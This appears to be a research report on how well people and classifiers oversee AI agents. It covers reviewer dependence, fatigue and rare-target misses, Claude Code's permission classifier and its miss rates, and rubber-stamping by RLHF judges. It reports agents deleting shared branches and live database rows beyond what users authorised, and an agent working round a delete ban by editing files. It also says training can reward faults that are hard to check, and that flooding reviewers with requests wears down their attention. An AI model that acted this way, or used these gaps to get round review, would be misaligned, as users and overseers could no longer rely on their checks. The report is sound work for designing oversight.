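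If *k* is Ben's own miss probability, the equations raise it after a miss by Ana to (1 + 19*k*)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6*k*)/7 for moderate, (1 + *k*)/2 for high and 1 for complete. With zero dependence it stays at *k*. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine all five into one expression, *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where the weight *a* runs from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (complete dependence). With *k* = 0.19 and ten harmful changes a month, the results are:

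| Dependence | Weight *a* | Chance that Ben misses a change Ana missed | Harmful changes that pass each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

At high dependence, three times as many harmful changes pass as the simple calculation predicts. At complete dependence, the company gets no extra protection from paying a second reviewer.

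If Ana misses a harmful change, Ben catches it with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*), so dependence removes a share *a* of the catches he would otherwise make. Dependence increases the rate of joint misses by a larger factor when the reviewers are better. If Ana and Ben each miss only 1% of harmful changes and their misses are independent, they should both miss one in 10,000. Low dependence raises that to about six in 10,000.

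The two reviewers' failures can be dependent even if the reviewers never talk to each other. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) distinguishes failures that share a cause, such as a confusing procedure, from failures that make the next task harder by adding stress or using up time. Shared causes are probably the bigger problem for reviewers, since Ben usually doesn't know that Ana missed anything.

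Some changes are harder to judge than others. Suppose half the harmful changes are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 33%. The average miss rate is still 19%. But both reviewers miss an easy change with probability 0.0025 and a hard one with probability 0.109, so about 0.56 harmful changes pass each month, close to the figure for moderate dependence. Squaring the average miss rate would give an estimate of only 0.36 per month.

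More harmful changes pass when both reviewers skip the same items. If Ana and Ben both skip the tenth of changes that come in late on Friday, and otherwise review independently, every harmful change in that tenth passes, along with 1% of the other harmful changes, for a total of about 1.1 a month. That is nearly what THERP predicts for high dependence, even though each reviewer's compliance and detection rates are the same as before.

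A shared misunderstanding can have a similar effect. SPAR-H is a simplified method based partly on THERP. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace dependence between larger tasks to a misunderstanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next. They conclude that a mistaken belief makes a later failure more likely, but a slip doesn't. If Ana means to press "reject" and hits "approve", Ben is no more likely to make a mistake. But if the agent's summary convinced her that a script only tidies up old files, it may well convince him too.

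In their view, new information breaks such a mindset by changing a person's understanding. Bringing in a different crew or letting time pass may help, but neither is certain to work. Showing Ben something Ana didn't see, such as a list of the files that the script would delete, is therefore a stronger remedy than adding a reviewer in another office who reads the same summary.

Analysts also disagree about whether to assume dependence by default. Under THERP, they assume dependence between small steps unless they can justify independence, whereas Whaley and Kelly want a compelling reason before assuming any between larger tasks. Two people reviewing the same change with the same tools are closer to THERP's case, so anyone who wants to multiply the two reviewers' miss rates should probably have to justify treating them as independent.

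IDHEAS gives analysts more specific questions. *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) has them ask whether two tasks share equipment or purpose, people, location or procedure, or happen close together in time. If any answer is yes, the analyst looks for ways that failure at one task worsens the conditions for the other. For one kind of link, where failure leaves people with a wrong idea of the situation, the quick version of the method uses values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 for low, medium and high impact. The formula for combining these values with the person's own error probability is algebraically the same as THERP's, with the new values in place of *a*. In the running example, the three values give about 0.44, 0.51 and 0.82 harmful changes a month. The effect is larger when several such links apply at once.

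Kichline and colleagues assume complete dependence when two tasks use the same procedure, the procedure is the likely cause of failure, and nothing between the tasks gives people a chance to recover. A review guide that tells everyone to read only the agent's summary could meet all three conditions. Ana and Ben might both follow the guide perfectly and still miss every fault the summary leaves out.

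### Student operators and tiny samples

According to Yang and Park, THERP's weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from an experiment in which students raised a simulated reactor's power from 2% to 50%. They chose students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator.

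They work backwards from the combined expression, counting how often a student who failed at one action also failed at a later one, comparing this with the chance of failing at the later action alone, and solving for *a*. The eight pairs of actions they list give values from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level, and five are at about 50% or higher.

The samples are far too small to support new weights. Each pair has 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. In one pair with a result of 100%, only one of 16 students failed at the earlier action, and that student also failed at the later one. All eight pairs include at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have given an estimate of zero.

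The value of *k* is also a problem. Yang and Park used a standard figure of 0.001 because they worried that the students' own failure rates already contained some dependence. But students failed at some of these actions in a quarter or a third of trials. In one pair, those who failed at the earlier action also failed at the later one about 53% of the time, which gives a dependence of 53% with *k* at 0.001. Students failed at the later action in a third of all trials, and using that rate as *k* lowers the estimate to 30%. The true dependence is probably between these two estimates, since a third is too high if it includes dependence and 0.001 is surely too low for these students.

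Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary. Its most useful suggestion for protocol designers may be that dependence was weaker when the two actions took place in different areas of the control interface, although the factors they tested explained only about 36% of the variation. The study doesn't establish how high dependence is, and it doesn't justify assuming that dependence is usually low.

### A person behind an automatic check

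Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers allows the same calculation with a larger sample. The testers refused only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%).

The testers' catch rate on the commands that the classifier missed was therefore only 38% of their usual rate. This corresponds to a weight *a* of 0.62, somewhat above THERP's high dependence. With 116 commands, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, and *a* from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even an *a* of 0.2 means stronger dependence than THERP's moderate level.

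The testers and the classifier judged the commands separately, so this dependence probably comes from commands that are hard for both. In ordinary use, a reviewer who knows that software has already checked a command may look at it less carefully. That would lower the reviewer's catch rate on all commands, in addition to the effect measured here.

A company that wants to put a person behind a classifier should therefore measure that person on what the classifier lets through, because an overall catch rate overstates how well they will do there. Ana, a much better reviewer, catches 81% of harmful items overall, but with the same weight of 0.62 she would catch only about 31% of those that got past the classifier. The weight might be lower for someone who knows things the classifier doesn't, for example that a database with "test" in its name holds real customer records. Anthropic still recommends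 that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This seems sensible even if the gain is small, since there are few such changes and a miss can do a lot of damage.

Adding a classifier behind a person works much better. Of the 910 commands that testers approved, the classifier blocked 800, or 88%, close to its overall rate of 89%. People missed so many ordinary dangerous commands that we can infer little about how hard a command was to spot from their missing it.

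If a command runs only when both the person and the classifier allow it, the order of the checks doesn't change the total number of dangerous commands caught. But suppose that commands the classifier allows run at once, and a person can overrule it on those it blocks. Only the 137 commands that both refused would then be stopped, or 13% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone.

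Claude Code has a limited version of this arrangement. If the classifier blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. A user who has just seen three blocks has good reason to be suspicious, and would probably do better than testers who saw an ordinary prompt. Nobody has published a measurement of how much better, and these prompts appear just after the agent has tried actions that the classifier flagged as dangerous.

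### Floors and caps

Multiplying small probabilities soon produces estimates too low to be credible. If seven independent reviewers each miss 19% of harmful changes, all seven will miss the same one about nine times in a million. But if the review screen shows everyone the wrong version of a file once in a thousand changes, that fault alone would make all seven fail over a hundred times more often than the calculated rate.

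For this reason, nuclear analysts often set a minimum for the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence. Presley and colleagues quote NRC guidance that suggests going no lower than about one in 100,000 without a justification, because it is hard to rule out events that the analysis leaves out, "even a heart attack". Later documents sometimes lower this minimum to one in a million. Presley and colleagues acknowledge that neither number has a particular technical basis.

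They give three other reasons for a floor. The software that adds up the risks discards very unlikely sequences, so an estimate that is too optimistic can cause it to discard an important sequence before anyone reviews it. Methods for judging dependence vary widely in quality. Real accidents also tend to involve more failures than a model contains. One review of 35 events at nuclear plants found that most involved between 6 and 12 small failures, none significant alone.

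Presley and colleagues nevertheless oppose applying a floor everywhere, because it treats a sequence with two chances to recover the same as one with five and gives operators no guidance on how to improve. It can also count one cause several times. If a heart attack could cause the crew to fail in two different sequences, a floor of one in 100,000 on each adds up to two in 100,000, even though both count the same heart attack. The researchers recommend keeping the best estimate and then recalculating with the floor. If the decision would change, analysts should examine the sequences responsible, checking for features such as independent sources of information and enough time to recover.

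The nuclear floors would be far too low for AI oversight. They apply to experienced, well-trained crews with tested procedures, whereas in Anthropic's experiment the classifier and the testers together let through about 10% of dangerous commands, ten thousand times the NRC's suggested minimum. An AI company could still use the idea by identifying a single event that would make all its reviewers fail at once, and not claiming a combined miss rate below the probability of that event.

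A cap limits the credit that an analyst gives to one human safeguard. Swain and Guttmann in effect gave the supervisor no credit when they rounded 0.0009 up to 0.001. A floor would not have done this, because it applies only when the combined probability gets very small, whereas a cap applies even if there is a single reviewer.

Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful changes a month and a classifier misses 11% of them, so 1.1 reach a human reviewer. If the company claims in its safety argument that the reviewer catches 90% of those, it predicts 0.11 harmful changes a month, or one every nine months. If reviewers do as badly as Anthropic's testers did on such commands, the real figure is about one a month. If the company can assume that reviewers catch at most 50%, it must predict 0.55 a month. To get back to 0.11, it must improve something else, for instance by reducing the classifier's miss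 rate from 11% to 2.2%.

A cap of 50% would be as arbitrary as the nuclear floors. It could also discourage a company from training its reviewers if better reviewing earned no extra credit. A fairer rule would make the cap a default that a company could raise only with evidence from harmful items that already passed the earlier checks.

A safety calculation that relies on software instead of human checks still has to include human error, because people configure and maintain the software. *Accounting for Human Error Probability in SIL Verification*, a paper on automatic safety systems in industry, argues that errors during testing and maintenance can dominate such a system's chance of failure. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a user's standing rule that allows every "python" command could otherwise let those commands bypass the classifier, so the software ignores rules that broad while the classifier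 is on.

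## How the number of review requests affects safety

The calculations so far used a fixed miss rate for each reviewer, regardless of the number of changes. In practice, the rate depends on the protocol. Each request uses some of the reviewer's attention, so reviewers tend to answer less carefully when a protocol sends more requests. People also get worse at spotting harmful requests when nearly all the requests they see are harmless.

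Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. If every action needs approval, the reviewer answers 1,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. If software can safely let 800 plainly harmless actions run without approval, the reviewer answers 200 requests, of which 5% are harmful. The reviewer still has ten harmful actions to find, but is less tired and comes across them more often.

### People miss what they rarely see

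The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search task. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for road hazards, weapons in baggage images and signs of cancer in mammograms.

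Experts at work also seem to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the sitting. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work. The radiologists also knew that the sitting was an experiment, but that should have made them less careful, if anything, because no patient was waiting for the result.

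Psychologists explain such misses with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell harmful items from harmless ones, and the criterion is how suspicious an item must look before the person reports it. For example, Ana might rate how suspicious each command looks from 0 to 10 and refuse anything above 5. After months of harmless commands, she might refuse only those above 8. Her sensitivity is unchanged, but with the higher criterion she misses more harmful commands and refuses fewer harmless ones.

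Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

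A change of criterion alone explains the radiologists' results less well. On the standard model, a shift large enough to raise their misses from 12% to 30% would have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but false alarms fell only to 20%. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 50 healthy cases, or to the radiologists paying less attention in their normal work.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low-prevalence effect mainly to inattention. The researchers had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays, and asked after a quarter of the displays whether the person had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering accounted for most of the effect in most of the analyses. This one online experiment relied on people's reports of their own thoughts,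 so it doesn't overturn the older explanation. If the mind-wandering explanation is right, though, some low detection is really a hidden failure to check. A reviewer whose mind has wandered may still have the file open, and a log of opened files would count that as compliance.

Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people learned after every display whether they had been right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A reviewer who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong gets similar feedback, even if the command did damage that the reviewer didn't see.

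The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including having two people search together and slowing down responses. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped was adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

### Attention over a long session

Even when the share of harmful items stays the same, people detect fewer of them as a session goes on. In 1948, Norman Mackworth showed that the performance of people watching for brief signals declined after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline Mackworth found, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second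 interruptions every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

Half of the decline typically occurs in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Researchers still disagree about whether people lose sensitivity, become less willing to report what they see, or briefly stop paying attention. One older account links the decline to the rarity of targets, suggesting that people expect too many at first and report fewer as they learn the true rate.

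These experiments are an imperfect model of reviewing an AI agent. A person who looks away from Mackworth's display can miss the signal permanently, whereas a permission request, like a mammogram, usually stays available until somebody responds to it. But this doesn't help if the reviewer no longer reads the requests.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to ask what share of an agent's actions a protocol should escalate if reviewers tire. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 with each review until it reaches 0.2, where it stays. If ℓ is the number of the current review, reliability is

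*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, the reviewer has a 98% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 26th request and a 60% chance at the 45th. From the 65th request onwards, the chance is 20%.

Turan combined this reviewer with an automatic guard that gave each of 125 actions a risk score. The guard escalated actions that scored above a threshold to the reviewer and let the rest run. Raising the threshold saves the reviewer's attention but lets more dangerous actions run without review. Turan tried different thresholds to find what share of actions to escalate so that the least danger got through.

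| Reviews before fatigue sets in (*C*) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two thirds. But this result comes from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, and Turan says it follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The decline over long sessions in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with a falling curve but provides little evidence about its shape.

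The 64% and 72% figures are unsuitable as targets. Turan chose mostly difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125, about two thirds, as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or a block. The dangerous share is surely much smaller in ordinary work, so the best share to escalate is probably smaller too. The model also leaves out recovery during breaks and the effect of dangerous actions being rare, and it assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes at the start.

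### When a filter is worth its mistakes

The model is more useful for working out how good a filter has to be. Suppose *C* = 25 and dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue. The reviewer's average reliability is about 87% over 50 requests but only about 56% over 100, because more than a third of the 100 arrive after reliability has reached its minimum.

Suppose a filter halves the load from 100 requests to 50, but lets a share *m* of the dangerous actions run without review. The reviewer catches 87% of the rest, so the protocol stops 0.87 × (1 − *m*) of all dangerous actions. This is better than the 0.56 stopped without the filter as long as *m* is below about 0.36, so a filter that misses a third of the dangerous actions would still improve safety.

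The same calculation gives very different limits for other loads:

| Requests without the filter | Requests with the filter | Average reliability without and with | The filter helps if it misses less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 100%, 100% | never helps |
| 50 | 25 | 87%, 100% | 13% |
| 100 | 50 | 56%, 87% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 24%, 27% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 24%, 87% | 73% |

A filter can't make a reviewer with only 20 requests safer, because that reviewer isn't tired. Halving a load of 1,000 doesn't help much either, because 500 requests are still far too many. An overloaded reviewer needs a much larger cut, and even a poor filter is worth having if it makes that cut.

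The 36% limit depends on how fast reviewers tire. If reliability fell by 0.01 per review instead of 0.02, the limit would be about 24%. The calculation also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but this doesn't affect the limit. If reliability were half as high at every point in the queue, both averages would halve and the limit would still be 36%.

Fatigue also changes the value of a second reviewer. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 requests between them. If they take 50 each, they catch 87% of the dangerous actions. If both review all 100 in the same order, they catch only about 69%, even if their misses are otherwise independent, because both are tired by the end of the queue. If Ben starts from the other end, they catch about 91%, because one of them is always fairly fresh. As described earlier, splitting the queue makes each request depend on one person. Having both review the full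 queue in opposite orders avoids this, but it works only for requests that can wait in a batch.

Anyone who wants a harmful action approved could tire a reviewer by sending many harmless requests, so limiting how many requests reach a person is also a security measure.

### How Claude Code screens actions

Claude Code's auto mode removes the user from most approval decisions. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283. The agent can read and search files, and edit those in the project folder, without being checked by a classifier. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

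The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on code or credentials the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass safeguards on shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The rules would now block this because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

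The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. Human reviewers who rely on the agent's summary do not have this protection.

Each command first goes through a quick check that tends to block borderline commands, and a slower check then re-examines whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let through more actions that should have been blocked. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier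 had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, the software asks the user instead, or ends the session if no user is present. This should give people fewer actions to review and make harmful ones less rare among them. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten harmful ones and 40 harmless ones, so about one in six blocked actions would be harmful. A person asked about those would have far more reason to look closely than someone approving all 10,000.

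Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use by having an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had already flagged. The agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Differences in how many sessions were flagged could also have created the gap, even if both modes had the same amount of serious harm. For example, if the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, and ten in each group were seriously harmful, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The result agrees with the experiment on 1,053 testers but adds only modest support.

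### A test with unclear instructions

The classifier did much worse in an independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode failed to stop 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

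Part of the problem was that the classifier did not check edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of the actions. When the agent lacked a command for deleting something, it often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested the system in April 2026, before a round of hardening in which Anthropic and the safety company Apollo Research cut the miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. But those attacks were malicious, so the lower rate doesn't show that the classifier has improved at judging vague instructions.

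Under Turan's assumptions, a reviewer facing 100 requests catches 56% of dangerous actions. A classifier that blocks actions by itself would beat that reviewer if it missed less than 44% of them. Auto mode's miss rate is well below 44% on Anthropic's tests and far above it on AmPermBench. Nobody has measured how people do on the AmPermBench tasks, but users have a clear advantage there because they know what they meant. Asking them "Did you want the shared copies deleted too?" uses their attention better than asking them to approve another routine command.

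### A company that doubled its output

Agents can also increase the reviewers' load by producing more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that output per engineer, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes), should double within a year. By April 2026, the number of pull requests per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been in early 2025, and about 90% of them were labeled as written by AI.

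The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The pull requests also got longer. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 89% also applies to early 2025, roughly nine times as many pull requests were going through without human review by the end of the period.

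Reviewers handled the extra load mostly by approving without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, so this doesn't prove rubber-stamping. Still, we would expect this pattern if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for close review and the company had used it up.

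He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and fixes were no more likely than new features to follow soon after an AI-written change. Automated review may have made up for the missing human review, or much of the human review may have been unnecessary. But developers mostly reverse changes when somebody notices a fault quickly, so the reversal rate is a poor measure of undiscovered security holes. The company also didn't assign AI tools at random and was unusually keen on them, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

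Public software projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The median gap between these and pull requests with signs of AI use was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it was due as much to who submitted the code as to the use of AI.

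### Which approvals to keep

Some companies have concluded that routine human approval isn't worth having. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, argued in June 2026 that people asked to approve one agent action after another start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false alarms. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports his argument and similar views from Google and IBM.

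Amazon's alternative is to make a person responsible for each agent without having them approve each step. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is held responsible. This may well make people more careful about which agents they deploy and what access they give them, but it can't undo damage such as a deleted database. To prevent such damage, Amazon relies on technical limits, including bans on some destructive actions and permissions tailored to each task. Brandwine admits that an agent refused permission to delete a database may look for another way to do it. He says telling the agent the reason for the ban gives much better results, but offers no figures.

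The case for human approval is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible or affect many systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that requires a person's approval for every such action. Other types of action can run automatically once people have approved about 95% of requests for that type without changes. This threshold comes from a single article by a practitioner, and nobody has tested it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests overall, so many types of action could qualify simply because people had stopped reading the requests.

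Brandwine objects to repeated approvals, but a company that reserves approval for high-stakes actions may need only a few a week, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

Limiting the number of review requests solves only the problem of fatigue. If a team approves five releases to its live systems each week, and one release in a thousand is harmful, reviewers will see a harmful one about once every four years, so they will have little reason to expect anything wrong. The team can improve its chances of catching harmful releases by selecting for signs of trouble as well as for high stakes. For example, it can ask for a closer review when a release changes files unrelated to the task. Reviewers would then see fewer releases, and a larger share of them would deserve suspicion.

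## When the human judges used in AI training do not judge as instructed

When judges skip checks during training, the developer learns less about which of the model's outputs are good, or learns something false. Collecting more judgements can make up for missing information, but it can't correct false information if the extra judges make the same mistakes.

### What rubber-stamping does to the training signal

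*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns judges' preferences into a training signal. The developer uses the preferences to train a reward model, a second AI that predicts what people would prefer, and then trains the main model to earn high scores from it. The reward model scores many answers that no person has read, so the judges' habits, good and bad, affect training well beyond the answers they saw.

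Suppose judges approve or reject one answer at a time. Careful judges approve a good answer with probability *g* and a bad one with probability *b*, and the model learns from the gap, *g* − *b*. If a share *q* of judges approves everything, the approval rates rise to *q* + (1 − *q*)*g* for good answers and *q* + (1 − *q*)*b* for bad ones. The gap shrinks to (1 − *q*)(*g* − *b*), so good answers are still approved more often, but by a smaller margin.

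A smaller gap takes more labels (recorded judgements) to tell from chance. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so rubber-stamping multiplies it by about 1/(1 − *q*)².

| Share of judges who approve everything (*q*) | Gap that remains | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1× |
| 0.2 | 80% | about 1.6× |
| 0.5 | 50% | about 4× |
| 0.9 | 10% | about 100× |

The last column is approximate because rubber-stamping also changes how much each label varies by chance. At *q* = 0.5, the true multiplier is about 6.6 if careful judges approve 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and about 3.1 if those rates are 60% and 40%.

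Judges who compare two answers and pick one at random have a similar effect. If careful judges prefer the better answer 70% of the time and half of all judges pick at random, the better answer wins 60% of the time, and its lead over the worse answer falls from 40 percentage points to 20.

For a developer, this kind of carelessness is mainly an expense. Collecting four times as many labels restores the signal, though it may cost a great deal.

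### When judges skip what is hard to check

The calculation assumed that judges skip easy and hard checks equally often. More plausibly, a judge reads a ten-line program and approves a 2,000-line one on trust. Suppose judges who do check approve 90% of good programs and 10% of bad ones, and that they check every short program. The approval rates then depend on how many long programs they skip:

| Program | Short, always checked | Long, half skipped | Long, all skipped |
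|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Bad | 10% | 55% | 100% |

If judges skip every long program, good and bad ones get the same approval rate, and no number of labels will separate them.

The differences across each row are more worrying. When a model cannot solve a task, judges approve a bad short program 10% of the time and a bad long one 55% of the time, even if they check half the long ones. Training therefore rewards the model for producing faults that are hard to check, whether or not it has anything like an intention to hide them. Once judges skip more than about 89% of long programs, they approve bad long programs more often than good short ones. Collecting more labels would only make the estimates of these misleading approval rates more precise.

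One way to remove this reward is to count anything unchecked as a failure. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes such a rule in a prompt for an AI judge of mathematics. The judge must mark a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it. This approach also penalizes good answers that are hard to check, and it works with human judges only if they admit what they haven't checked.

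### Annotators who hand the work to an AI

Several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work, according to Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The firings show that some annotators (people paid to label data) break the rules, but not how many.

The practice is hard to detect. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites evidence that many online workers use language models for tasks such as summarising abstracts, and notes that existing detectors mostly look for differences in writing style. A click on "answer A is better" gives these detectors no writing to examine. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data have no ground-truth label for each item and that annotators really do differ, so a developer can't simply compare the click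 with a right answer. An annotator who disagrees with everyone else may be careless or may just have different taste.

Annotators who submit a chatbot's labels harm the training signal differently from those who label at random. The chatbot may well judge better than a tired person, but its labels reflect its own preferences, and it will make the same mistakes for every annotator who uses it. If it resembles the model in training, it may also approve the faults that the developer wanted people to catch.

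Annotators who are given an AI's suggestions as part of their task tend to follow them. In an experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model made people more confident but no faster. They adopted the suggestions so readily that the mix of labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade the model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who graded a model this way would overestimate how closely it matched people's independent judgments.

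Other annotators do the work themselves but give labels that mean little. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or make one up on the spot. They looked for annotators who gave inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets. Removing these annotators moved mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Their answers were therefore not just random noise, which would have left the average rating about the same when removed.

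Some of those reversals could be chance, since removing a few people can change the result of a close vote. A shift of 13 points is harder to explain by chance and suggests that the inconsistent annotators leaned in one direction, and more labels from similar people would not correct that. But these annotators may also have held different standards from the others. If so, the filter removed some real opinions along with the noise.

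### Debates that end in one small question

If people skip what is hard to check, one remedy is to give them something easier to check. In AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI (here called the proponent) defends an answer, another (the critic) attacks it, and a person decides who wins. In many versions, the two AIs narrow their disagreement to a single small question, and the person answers only that question.

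In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe a debate about a large change to a company's software. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value, and the proponent traces through the function to defend it. The dispute narrows to one call to a software library, and then to whether the live system runs the version the documentation describes. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the change.

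The result of the whole debate now depends on a person checking one version number, though they are surely more likely to do that than to check 2,000 lines of code. The mathematical work on debate represents human judgement as an oracle, which takes a question and returns an answer. The proofs show that the debate reaches the conclusion the oracle's answers support, but the truth of those answers is a separate assumption.

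*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that a person needs to settle only a fixed number of questions, no matter how long the argument is. In the simplest version, the proponent writes out every step, the critic points to one it disputes, and the judge checks that step. If the judge is always right, an honest critic can always expose a false argument.

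A more realistic version lets people disagree at random. Suppose the proponent is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because its methods are flawed. The proponent must state what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If the critic objects, the protocol asks many raters, and the proponent wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The number of raters doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but with the constants in the published protocol, settling one dispute takes roughly 20 million answers even in a favourable case. The result therefore has theoretical rather than practical value.

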